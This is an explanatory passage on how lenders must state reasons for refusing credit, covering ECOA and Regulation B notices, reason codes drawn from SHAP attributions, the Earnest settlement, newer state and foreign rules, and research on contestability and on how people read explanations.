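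A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the lender used a credit agency's report. The lender must name the agency and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of her report and dispute errors. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent credit enquiries. The lender must still give the ECOA reasons, so one letter can contain two lists, one explaining the refusal and one explaining the score. An applicant whose file contains somebody else's missed payment may find the agency's name and the notice of her right to dispute errors more useful than either list.

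### Reason codes and two sample notices

The first sample form in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* is a checklist of 23 reasons plus "other". The reasons include "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "Excessive obligations in relation to income". Lenders commonly store such reasons as numbered *reason codes* so that software can insert the matching phrase into a letter.

The checklist is only a sample, and a lender breaks the rule if it ticks the closest available reason when the real one is not listed. In the appendix's example, a lender that accepts references only from banks must write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would lead the applicant to look for the wrong kind.

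For the refused applicant in the loan example, a vague notice might read:

> Thank you for your application. We considered it carefully under our lending policy. Unfortunately, you did not reach the score we require.

A specific one might read:

> We have refused your loan application. The principal reasons were:
>
> - your debt repayments are high compared with your income
> - your credit record shows a missed payment
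>
> Your credit record came from the agency named below. You can get a free copy within 60 days of receiving this letter, and dispute anything in it that is wrong.

Both notices would also need the lender's name and address and a standard paragraph about discrimination. The vague notice is polite and easy to read, but it uses both evasions that Regulation B rules out. The specific notice gives more than the minimum, since "obligations in relation to income" and "delinquent credit obligations" would probably have been enough.

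### Which reasons are the principal ones

The commentary describes two ways to pick reasons from a credit score, and accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed.

Compared with the average applicant described earlier, our applicant lost 2 points on income, 6 on her debt ratio and 6 on missed payments. The specific notice therefore lists her debt ratio and missed payments as the principal reasons.

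The other method can produce different reasons. Suppose the people who barely passed had an average income of 46, an average debt ratio of 0.40 and an average of half a missed payment, which gives a score of 20 + 23 − 16 − 3 = 24. Compared with them, our applicant lost 3 points on income, none on debt and 3 on missed payments. The notice would now list income and missed payments, and would no longer list her debt ratio. The scorecard and the refusal are the same in both cases, and the law expressly permits both methods.

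She couldn't tell from either letter which change would be enough. Fixing either of the problems in the specific notice would have got her the loan, but she doesn't know whether she has to fix one or both, or how far her debts have to fall. If she cut her debt ratio to 0.30 and applied again with everything else unchanged, she would score 22 and be refused again. A large enough raise would also have got her the loan, but the notice doesn't mention income.

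### Getting reasons out of a complex model

The accepted methods suit a scorecard, which assigns points to each factor. A model made of hundreds of decision trees has no such points, so the lender has to use an attribution method such as SHAP. It would typically choose a reference group, calculate how much each feature contributes to the difference between the applicant's score and the group's, and set aside the features that helped the applicant. It would then combine features that measure much the same thing, translate the largest remaining contributions into reason codes, and print up to four on the notice.

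Combining related features can change the order of the reasons. Suppose a model has five features for late payments, each of which lowers an applicant's score by 2 points, and one feature for income, which lowers it by 3. Income comes first if the lender ranks the features one by one, but late payments come first, with 10 points, if it groups them. Grouping seems more sensible here, because the applicant would think of late payments as one problem, but a lender can do either without changing the model.

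It is also hard to know whether the result is "substantially similar" to the results of the two accepted methods, because the model assigns no points to individual factors.

### The CFPB's withdrawn circulars

In two circulars, the CFPB set out how it thought existing law applied to complex models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it said that lenders had to give specific reasons even when their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons, which in effect meant they couldn't use a model they were unable to explain. In the second, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI could not rely on the sample checklist when none of its reasons was accurate or specific enough. It also wanted more detail about unusual data, so a lender that cut someone's credit because of what she bought could not simply write "purchasing history".

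Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents.

The withdrawal did not change Regulation B, which has no exception for complex models. Appendix C, which is part of the regulation, still bans lenders from ticking the nearest reason. Lenders no longer face the agency's stricter reading of "specific", though a court might adopt it independently.

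The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the new rule removes liability for practices that have discriminatory effects without discriminatory intent, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes concerns the statement of reasons, and the commentary on reasons in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still stands. Cooley also describes a wider federal retreat from fair-lending supervision, so lenders have the same duty to give reasons but probably face less federal scrutiny.

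While they were still checking, CFPB examiners found some lenders' methods for choosing reasons inadequate. In a January 2025 issue of its *Supervisory Highlights*, the CFPB described credit card lenders whose models used more than a thousand variables, and reported that examiners had directed lenders to test and validate their methods. The issue doesn't name the lenders or count the faulty letters, so it doesn't show how many applicants received a wrong reason.

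### What went wrong at Earnest

In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, according to the office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The terms are in the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Earnest denied the allegations and admitted nothing.

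When employees refused an application by hand, they chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. According to the state, versions of this menu left out some educational variables that Earnest's models used, such as the rank of the applicant's school, the type of degree and the *cohort default rate* (the average rate at which a school's former students default on their loans). An employee whose real reason was missing picked another one.

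Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically. Sometimes this model failed to produce a specific reason, and an employee had to work out why the underwriting model had refused the application without being able to see how it had reached that result.

A false reason can hide possible discrimination as well as a mistake. Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model used the cohort default rate of an applicant's school, which the state alleged made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised. An applicant refused partly because of her school's rate might have received a letter giving a different reason, and would have had no reason to suspect a problem with the use of that rate.

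The settlement requires Earnest to use methods that ensure interpretable models, to be able to check every reason on every notice for accuracy, and to make all reasons specific and accurate. The second requirement is probably the most useful. Earnest's refinancing model began as a scorecard with variables and weights chosen by people, so it was highly readable. Its notices could still be wrong because the menu of reasons didn't match the scorecard. An interpretable model makes such an error easier to find, but somebody still has to compare the notice with the score.

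The $2.5 million also covered allegations about discrimination and poor oversight, and the settlement doesn't put a price on the notices alone.

### Colorado and California from January 2027

Two states will soon require explanations for a wider range of decisions, including those about jobs, housing, education and health care. Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, never took effect. The legislature replaced it in May 2026 with Senate Bill 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

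The Colorado law covers technology that processes personal data to "make, guide or assist" an important decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The output must materially influence the decision, but a human can still make the decision. After an adverse outcome, the deployer has 30 days to send a plain-language description of the technology's role, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

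According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the deployer's disclosure must describe the decision and the system's role, explain the person's rights, and offer a simple way to request more information. That information includes the system's name, developer and version number, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The version number matters because a later release might not have made the same decision. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

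Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that banks must show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them and give them a way to correct it. Zweifel-Keegan notes that people can correct facts but can't demand correction of opinions, predictions or scores. Our applicant could dispute the missed payment but couldn't demand a score of 24.

Colorado's Attorney General had to write the detailed rules. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, the August draft required the principal reasons for the outcome and treated references to "internal policies" as insufficient. This requirement is close to Regulation B's, but extends to jobs and housing. An interim draft followed on 6 October. The US Chamber of Commerce objected that businesses would get the final rules only shortly before they had to comply.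 Crenshaw (2026) points out in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the state's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" doesn't bind it later.

Colorado has since adopted its rules, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2 December 2026). The rules expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, so the duties extend to decisions about existing loans. They also specify when a company may decline a request for human review.

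California's regulations under its consumer privacy law require compliance from the same day. They apply only to businesses above certain sizes, and only where the technology replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making. To count as human involvement, according to Zweifel-Keegan, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A business that meets this test avoids the duties, much as it would under the GDPR.

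Before a covered business uses the technology, it must tell people how the technology works and, in most cases, how to opt out. Afterwards, people can ask for the system's purpose, its output about them, how it processed their data to produce that output, and how the business used the output. This is more than an adverse action notice contains, but people get it only if they ask. Our applicant might not benefit at all, because California's privacy law exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law already covers, including data from much ordinary lending.

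### Britain's six types of explanation

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the European Union, but since February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has given organisations more freedom to make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. They must still inform people about those decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. British courts may consider the Court of Justice's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet*, but it doesn't bind them.

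The most detailed British advice is older than this Act. In 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute, a research body, published *Explaining decisions made with AI*. It is guidance, not a binding code, and divides explanations into six types:

| Type | What it covers | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Why the system reached this result | A high debt ratio and a missed payment left her below the cut-off |
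| Responsibility | Who built and runs the system, and who can review the result | The lender's credit team, with contact details |
| Data | Which data the system used, and how | Income from her application; the missed payment from a credit agency |
| Fairness | How the organisation guards against biased decisions | How the lender compares results for different age groups |
| Safety and performance | How accurate, reliable and secure the system is | How well past scores predicted repayment |
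| Impact | How the decision may affect the person and others | Whether the refusal could affect her next application |

An American notice gives a limited version of the rationale explanation and, if a credit agency was involved, part of the data explanation. The British guidance asks organisations to choose which of the six types to include in a letter according to the sector, the possible effects on the person, the kind of data, the urgency and the audience. An applicant would usually want the rationale and a contact first, while an auditor would care more about fairness and performance.

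This flexibility is sensible, but it makes the guidance hard to enforce. An examiner can show that citing "insufficient score" as a reason breaks Regulation B, but would find it much harder to show that a lender gave too little weight to the impact explanation.

### Canada's rules for agencies, banks and insurers

Canada has separate rules for government and finance. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019, and departments had to comply from April 2020. It covers federal systems that make or support administrative decisions about people outside government, such as whether to grant a benefit. Departments must assess a system's likely impact and give people a meaningful explanation of how and why it reached the decision. The impact level determines how departments must deliver the explanation. For a system with little impact, a general explanation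 on a website can be enough.

Banks and insurers answer to a different body, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions. Its Guideline E-23 on managing the risks of models, including AI, takes effect on 1 May 2027. In July 2026, Friesen noted in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* that banks and insurers had less than a year to prepare. The guideline calls for institutions to document and understand their models well enough to satisfy the supervisor, but it doesn't require them to send refused borrowers a letter explaining the decision.

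Québec's private-sector privacy law is closer to the European approach. Since September 2023, a person subject to a fully automated decision can ask the business for the personal information used to make the decision and for the reasons and principal factors behind it. The business must also give the person a chance to present their views to someone who can review the decision.

### A short list or a fuller account

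The short American list has practical advantages. CK spent years in court trying to get an explanation over a ten-euro phone contract, while an American applicant should have her reasons within weeks, even if she has to request them first. A few standard phrases are cheap to produce, disclose little to competitors and are easy for an examiner to compare with a lender's records. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* says ECOA notices are meant to make lending decisions transparent, and even a bare reason code provides some transparency by revealing a factor the applicant didn't know about.

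The case for a fuller account is that people need something specific to dispute. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on Colorado's interim draft, gives an example in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. A rejected job applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If she learns that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can question the record, the requirement or how the employer applied it.

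American law requires more than a data category, but it permits reasons that give almost as little detail. Our applicant's notice doesn't include her debt ratio, so she can't tell that the lender counted a loan she has already repaid. An explanation of how different data would have changed the result, as suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet*, would help her more with her next application.

A lender can provide much of both in a few words: "Your debt repayments take up 40% of your income. At 25%, we would have approved the loan." Nothing in Regulation B prevents this, and telling one applicant one threshold reveals only part of even a simple formula. For most refusals, lenders would probably do better to send two or three reasons with figures automatically and give a fuller account on request than to do either alone.

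### How anyone finds out that a notice is wrong

An applicant who receives a false but plausible reason usually can't tell that it's false. The Attorney General found the faults at Earnest by examining the company's models, menus and internal messages, which applicants couldn't see. A collection of refusal letters would show which lenders still write "insufficient score", but not which of the specific reasons are true.

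Settlements show how notices can fail, but they are a poor guide to how often they fail. Enforcers choose which companies to investigate, and companies often settle before a court tests the allegations. The Earnest document mentions inaccurate reasons "in some instances" but gives no count. It also has no evidence on whether applicants understood the accurate notices.

To estimate an error rate, someone would have to take a random sample of notices, rerun the model on each applicant's stored data and compare the results with the printed reasons. Earnest must now keep much of the data needed for this, including each application's inputs, the model's prediction and how the company used it. It must also keep an inventory of its models' parameters and the dates each was in use.

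## What explanation methods can and cannot establish

Courts and researchers often defend explanations on the ground that they let people challenge decisions. The Court of Justice reasoned this way in *Dun & Bradstreet*, and Wachter and colleagues listed contesting a decision among their aims for counterfactuals. An applicant who knows why she was refused can object, but getting the refusal reversed is harder because she has to show that it was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, worked out what that requires and whether the usual explanation methods help.

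### What makes a refusal wrong

A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay but can't observe this. In this framework, a decision is *normatively correct* if it matches that fact. "Normative" here refers to the lender's own aims, whatever anyone else thinks of them.

No lender can meet this standard every time, because it has to decide before it knows whether the applicant will repay. It therefore sets a threshold for acceptable risk, such as approving anyone with more than a 90% chance of repaying. A decision is *epistemically correct* if it applies that threshold to the true probability of repayment among people with the applicant's true features. The actual decision can differ because the lender has only a model's estimate of that probability and only the features on file.

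Suppose 93% of people with our applicant's true figures repay, but her 18 points correspond to an estimate of 85%. The refusal is epistemically incorrect because 93% is above the threshold. It could still be normatively correct if she is one of the 7% who would default.

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels of contestability, from strongest to weakest:

| Level | What the applicant can show |
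|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true features warranted approval under the lender's own threshold |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about some case close to hers |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is off for some case close to hers, even if the decision is right |

Only the top two give the lender a reason to reverse the refusal. Most models make some mistakes, so a mistake in a similar case is weak evidence that the model made one in hers.

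### An error somewhere nearby

Explanation methods describe how a model behaves but don't show whether it is right. To judge that, the applicant also needs an expectation of how the model should behave. Freiesleben and colleagues pair three methods with three common expectations and assume that each expectation is correct.

A counterfactual can conflict with the expectation that very similar people should get the same decision. To illustrate this, the researchers trained a decision tree on 800 German credit records. It refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 and would have approved the same person for 1,382. If both requests deserve the same answer, one of the tree's answers is wrong, but nothing indicates which. Perhaps the lender should have refused both. (The researchers let this tree overfit. It was right 68% of the time on data where approving everybody would have been right about 70%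 of the time, so such oddities are probably rarer in a model a bank would use.)

An example adapted from the paper's appendix shows how the error can be in the model's estimate for the neighbour. Each applicant has one feature, x, which is between 0 and 1 and equals their true chance of repaying. The model estimates that chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise. The lender approves applicants whose estimate is above 0.5.

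- At x = 0.20 the model estimates 0.40 and refuses, which is correct.
- At x = 0.26 it estimates 0.52 and approves, which is wrong.

The applicant at 0.20 receives a counterfactual that exposes a real error, but the error is that someone with only a 26% chance of repaying would get a loan.

LIME can contradict the expected direction of a feature's effect. At x = 0.60 the same model slopes downwards, so LIME would show that a higher x lowers the chance of approval. A higher x should raise it, and the model's estimate of 0.80 is wrong. Yet the model correctly approves everyone with x between 0.5 and 0.7. The conflict therefore establishes only that the model gives an inaccurate probability somewhere nearby. Even this conclusion requires LIME's small model to fit the large one closely, with an average squared error smaller than the variance of the feature's own term.

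*Anchors*, a successor to LIME, looks for a short rule under which the model makes the same decision in nearly all similar cases. This rule can conflict with a belief about what should be sufficient, for example that good savings justify a long loan. If the belief is correct and enough cases satisfy both rules, the model must be wrong about some of them. An applicant who was refused a long loan despite good savings could also conclude that her own refusal was wrong, but she wouldn't need an anchor to work that out.

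The expectations can also be mistaken. A lender may treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract, and a very high income sometimes goes with unstable self-employment.

The applicant in the loan example wouldn't get even this far, because each weight in the scorecard points in the direction most people would expect and no tiny change in her figures would flip the decision. The proofs cover only these three methods and expectations, though Freiesleben and colleagues believe the conclusion extends to other explanation methods.

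### Evidence that can overturn a refusal

The clearest evidence that a refusal was incorrect is proof that the applicant's data were wrong and that the model would have approved her with the correct data. This assumes that the model is right, but a lender could hardly dispute that without casting doubt on all its other decisions.

Suppose the missed payment belongs to another customer. The applicant's corrected score is 18 + 6 = 24, which reverses the refusal. The attribution alone cannot reveal this error. It assigns −6 to missed payments regardless of who missed the payment, because it only describes how the scorecard used the recorded value of 1. The applicant can find the error if the lender shows her that value and she knows that she has never missed a payment.

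An attribution can draw attention away from the error. Suppose instead that the missed payment is hers, but the lender recorded her income as 40 when it was 52. Income has the smallest attribution, −2, so the American notice described earlier would leave it out. Yet correcting it would also bring her to 24. Ranking features by contribution is therefore a poor way to decide which data an applicant should check, and a lender would do better to list every feature.

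Freiesleben and colleagues also want applicants to be able to run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs to see whether a correction would matter. This is harder for lenders to accept because the scorecard formula contains only four numbers, and anyone with the scores for four well-chosen inputs could calculate all of them.

Another kind of evidence concerns facts that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating can produce drafts and a version history, and our applicant might show that she missed the payment because her bank's systems failed. Freiesleben and colleagues call this *overruling evidence* if considering it would change the decision. They support the idea with a proof that ideal models with more information make no more wrong decisions, on average, than ideal models with less.

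As stated, that result holds for a threshold of 50% but can fail for a cautious lender. For example, if 92% of 200 applicants who look alike would repay, a lender with a 90% threshold approves them all and makes 16 mistakes. If new evidence then splits them into 100 people with a 99% chance of repaying and 100 with an 85% chance, the lender refuses the second group. It now makes 86 mistakes, wrongly approving 1 person and wrongly refusing 85. The total cost still falls, because a 90% threshold implies that a default costs nine times as much as a lost good customer. Measured in lost good customers, the cost drops from 144 to 94. More evidence therefore helps the lender, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of people with a justified grievance.

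The remaining kind of evidence comes from other models. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as a random seed, and repeating it with different choices can produce models that perform about equally well but disagree about particular people, which researchers call *predictive multiplicity*. If 70 of 100 such models refuse our applicant and 30 approve her, at least 30 are wrong, whichever decision is right. So a model picked at random from this process has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the smaller share is always a lower bound on the chance of error, provided her data are correct.

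The bound is the smaller of two shares, so it can't exceed 50% and never shows on its own that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. Disagreement between models is therefore a good reason for a person to look at the case again, but a weaker reason to reverse the refusal than an incorrect record would be.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all this evidence. The right to express one's point of view seems to cover additional facts. Their other claims go well beyond *Dun & Bradstreet*, which gave customers no general right to test a model themselves. Nothing in the judgment suggests that a lender must train a hundred models to see whether their results differ.

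### When a counterfactual is enough

Huang and Grote (2026) set a lower standard for contestability in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. They count a decision as contestable if the person has enough evidence to justify a review, even if that evidence would not justify overturning the decision. By that standard, the German applicant whom the tree would have approved for a slightly larger loan can probably contest the decision, since most loan officers would want to look into that.

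They also consider discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues set aside to concentrate on factual errors. In one of their examples, an employer's model rejects a man called Kenji. It would have accepted him with one more year of experience, but also if he had been white and everything else had stayed the same. The counterfactual about race can do more than point to an error in a similar case, because Kenji can use it to object to his own rejection without proving that he would have been good at the job.

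But Kenji may never receive that counterfactual. A company has reason to pick something he can change, such as his experience, whether it wants to help him with his next application or avoid trouble. Giving him every relevant counterfactual is also difficult. A model that rejects a Black woman might still reject her if she were a white woman or a Black man, but accept her if she were a white man. With ten protected features, there are 1,023 combinations to check. Even then, a model could discriminate through postcodes without using race at all.

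Huang and Grote reach almost the same conclusion about data errors as Freiesleben and colleagues. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. If the bank told her that a ratio below a certain figure would have been enough, and her real ratio was already below it, she would notice the error. But the bank might send her a counterfactual about a different feature. Asking her to confirm her data would be cheaper and would catch the mistake whichever feature it affected.

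Counterfactuals can also help people find overruling evidence. Huang and Grote describe a vegan, Yaojun, whom a hospital's model classifies as at high risk of chronic fatigue. The model would have given him a lower risk if he ate meat, presumably because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the usual reasoning doesn't apply to him. Once he learns that his diet made the difference, he knows to bring up his thalassaemia.

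That takes more medical knowledge than most patients have. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the field. They admit this would be expensive. It might make sense for a mortgage or a medical decision, but it is hard to imagine for a 10-euro phone contract.

### Explanation and justification

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, thinks credit applicants need a justification rather than a technical explanation. A technical explanation describes how a system reached its result. A justification, in his sense, gives the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument that leads from them to the decision.

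Górski borrows from philosophers of science the distinction between how someone arrives at a conclusion and the reasons that support it. People expect a judge to give reasons based on law, not to describe which neurons fired or how their mind wandered during the hearing. A judge who consults an expert also can't just write that the expert has decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score shouldn't be able to just cite the score. He reads Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive this way because it requires the lender to explain the significance and effects of the processing as well as its logic. In his view, giving consumers weights and formulas would be a "regulatory fiction" that complies on paper but helps nobody.

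"Missed payments: −6" gives the applicant nothing to argue with, because it doesn't explain why a missed payment should count for that much. To justify the decision, the lender might say that it has to check whether she can afford the loan, that repayments already take 40% of her income, and that a missed payment suggests she is struggling to keep up. She could dispute any of these points.

This letter would read just as well if the scorecard had refused her for some other reason. At Earnest, according to the state, employees picked acceptable-sounding reasons from a menu that did not include the real one. An appeal court can set aside a judgment because the judge's written reasons are unsound, but our applicant's score stays at 18 whatever the letter says.

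German company directors who rely on an expert must check the advice for plausibility. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) argues that this includes examining the expert's report for wrong assumptions, missing information and contradictions. Some lawyers say AI advice needs no explanation because directors never had to examine an expert's thought process, and Fresz and colleagues reject that argument. They warn that a plausible but incorrect explanation can make people rely on a system too readily. They also see no reason to hold machines only to the standard of human explanations if better ones are technically possible.

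Górski still relies on technical results, since he expects staff to turn them into a justification, but he doesn't say how anyone would check that the justification matches the score. Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé (2025), in *How should an explanation be?*, treat explainability and "justificability" as separate requirements of European law, which seems the better approach. They distinguish reasons that count in favour of an action from reasons that motivate it. A stranger's missed payment may have led the lender to refuse our applicant, but it doesn't count in favour of refusing her. To see that, she needs to know both what the scorecard used and why the lender thinks it matters.

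### Why two attribution methods disagree

Checking a justification against an attribution only helps if the attribution is reliable, and two methods can give different answers about the same decision. *Input×Gradient*, one of the methods that Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, compares, multiplies each feature's value by how steeply the output changes with it. SHAP, for a simple sum like the scorecard, uses the distance from the average applicant instead:

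| Feature | Input×Gradient | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 × 40 = +20 | 0.5 × (40 − 44) = −2 |
| Debt ratio | −40 × 0.40 = −16 | −40 × (0.40 − 0.25) = −6 |
| Missed payments | −6 × 1 = −6 | −6 × (1 − 0) = −6 |

Income was the strongest point in her favour according to Input×Gradient but counted against her according to SHAP. Both calculations are correct, but Input×Gradient in effect compares her with someone who has no income, debts or missed payments.

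Methods can still disagree when they use the same reference point. In the variation where the lender deducts a further 4 points from anyone with both a debt ratio above 0.30 and a missed payment, her score is 14, and SHAP assigns −2 to income and −8 to each of the other features. A method that multiplies her distance from the average by the slope at her own position still gives −2, −6 and −6. It leaves out the 4 points because a tiny change in her debt ratio of 0.40 doesn't bring it below 0.30.

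On real data, nobody knows the correct attribution. Katakam therefore generated artificial data from known formulas, trained neural networks on them, and compared each method's ranking of the features with the true one. When the formula added features up, the correlation with the true ranking was 0.70 for LIME and 0.64 for SHAP, where 1 is perfect agreement. When features interacted, the correlation fell to 0.23 for LIME and 0.47 for SHAP, and about half of SHAP's total attribution went to features that the formula didn't use.

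Katakam's own method ranked first on all three datasets, so an independent test would be useful. The "true" attributions also describe the formula behind the data, which isn't necessarily what the network learned. The networks fitted their training data perfectly, including the random noise, so they may have relied on some irrelevant features, in which case SHAP's attributions to those features would have been correct. The results are better evidence of whether an attribution reveals how the world works than of whether it is faithful to the model.

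Fresz and colleagues note that there is no established way to settle disagreements between explanation methods. They suggest running several and treating agreement as a sign of correctness, though not a guarantee. A lender that runs several could report whichever result it prefers, so it should probably have to choose its method and reference point before it sees any applications.

### Matching methods to legal duties

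Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, ranked ten explanation methods by how well they suit the AI Act. A legal expert among them coded whom each explanation duty addresses, what the explanation must cover and when it is due. The team then translated the duties into seven properties:

- *Faithfulness:* the explanation includes no irrelevant features, leaves out no relevant ones, and covers the model's full reasoning.
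- *Robustness:* similar cases get similar explanations, and the explanation is hard to manipulate.
- *Complexity:* the explanation is short, and has the right level of detail.

One analysis of the EU AI Act classified brevity as mandatory and full coverage as unnecessary for explanations under Article 86, which gives affected people a right to an explanation. It did the reverse for the technical documentation under Article 11.

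The researchers scored each method from 1 to 5 on every property, based on the literature. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and the researchers changed all of them. They gave mandatory properties a weight of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partly required ones 0.5, then averaged the results within and then across the three groups. They also excluded methods that explain something other than what needs explaining. For example, a chart of average effects can't explain a single refusal.

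| AI Act provision | Highest-scoring methods (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| Article 86: explanation to the affected person | SHAP 0.80, Anchors 0.68, RuleSHAP 0.67 |
| Articles 13–14: information for deployers, human oversight | SHAP 0.84, RuleSHAP 0.70, partial dependence plots 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV: technical documentation | SHAP 0.76, RuleSHAP 0.73, partial dependence plots 0.70 |

RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to build if-then rules, and partial dependence plots show how the average prediction changes with a feature.

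SHAP's lead looks solid, but averaging the scores produces some odd rankings below it. Anchors came second for Article 86 despite getting the lowest possible score for giving similar explanations in similar cases, which the researchers had coded as mandatory. Its brevity made up for this in the average. A court would be unlikely to accept an unstable explanation just because it is short. The rankings barely changed when the researchers varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they didn't test the effect of errors in the 1-to-5 scores. They acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove compliance.

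Much of SHAP's lead comes from the perfect 5 that the researchers gave exact SHAP values on two of the faithfulness properties. Faster approximations can be less faithful. Fresz and colleagues are more cautious, writing that neither SHAP nor LIME necessarily gives a correct account of the model.

Fresz and colleagues compared three areas of law in 2024 and found that each requires explanations with a different set of properties. A director who checks AI advice needs a consistent explanation, meaning one that stays the same when the method runs again, and a permanent record in case of a lawsuit. Someone who exercises a right to explanation also needs consistency, and a way to object. An engineer looking for defects under product safety law doesn't need a short explanation and can use an inconsistent method, because running it several times may reveal more faults. All three need correctness,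 which Fresz and colleagues consider among the hardest properties to achieve.

They accordingly recommend feature attributions for directors, attributions together with counterfactuals for affected people, and interpretable models or explanations of the whole model for product safety. They doubt that a counterfactual alone can satisfy the right to explanation, because it reveals little about how the system reached the decision. The Court of Justice was less demanding a few months later, when it suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet* that a national court might accept a statement of how different data would have changed the result.

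## Studies of how people read and use explanations

Whether a refused customer can use a counterfactual, or any other explanation, is something researchers can test. Several teams have done so, mostly with volunteers who imagine a decision. Their results are easy to confuse because they measure four different outcomes:

- *Satisfaction:* the reader likes the explanation or finds it easy.
- *Trust:* the reader believes that the system or decision is sound, or follows its advice.
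- *Comprehension:* the reader correctly answers questions about the explanation.
- *Ability to act:* the reader can correct an error, challenge the decision or do better next time.

An applicant can be happy with a clear, polite letter and still check the wrong figure.

### Readers fill in what an explanation leaves out

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) began with interviews of nine people who had applied for a credit card before and had no training in machine learning. Each read about "Alex", who wanted a higher credit limit and had received a score of 31 from a neural network. They then saw three explanations, one at a time: a chart of SHAP feature attributions, a counterfactual, and a set of response curves. A response curve shows how Alex's score would change if one feature changed and the others stayed the same.

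The interviewers asked the same four questions about each explanation: which three features mattered most, whether a certain feature helped or hurt Alex, whether his score would go up or down if that feature increased, and what he could change to reach a score of 50. None of the three explanations contains the answers to all four.

The interviewees generally read correctly what an explanation did contain. When the answer was missing, they rarely noticed and worked one out anyway:

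- Four of the nine used the attribution chart to predict what would happen if a feature increased.
- Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones.
- All nine ranked the features by the slope or shape of their curves.

One interviewee saw that three features had counted against Alex and reasoned, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". In the loan example, the debt ratio has an attribution of −6, so the same reasoning would lead our applicant to borrow more. The mistake about counterfactuals is less absurd but probably more common. If the lender tells her that a debt ratio of 0.25 would have been low enough for approval, she may well conclude that debt was the main reason for the refusal, although the missed payment lowered her score by just as many points.

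More information didn't reliably help. When the interviewees saw all three explanations side by side, they tended to stick with a favourite and use the others to confirm what they already believed. A chatbot that answered their questions with further explanations often failed to correct their original mistake because it never pointed the mistake out. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because readers can't tell what to conclude from them without knowing details of the method that the explanation omits.

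### Stating the limits of an explanation

The researchers then ran an online experiment with 316 people. About half saw attribution charts and the rest saw response curves. Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of three conditions:

- the explanation alone, with a brief note about what it shows
- the explanation and a chatbot that pointed out when a question went beyond it, and why
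- the explanation and a chatbot that did this and then supplied another explanation containing the answer

Participants in the chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. All participants then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. The explanation contained the answer to four of these questions. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

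| Condition | Attribution chart: answer present | Attribution chart: answer absent | Response curves: answer absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation alone | 67.6% correct | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot states the limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot states the limits and supplies the answer | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

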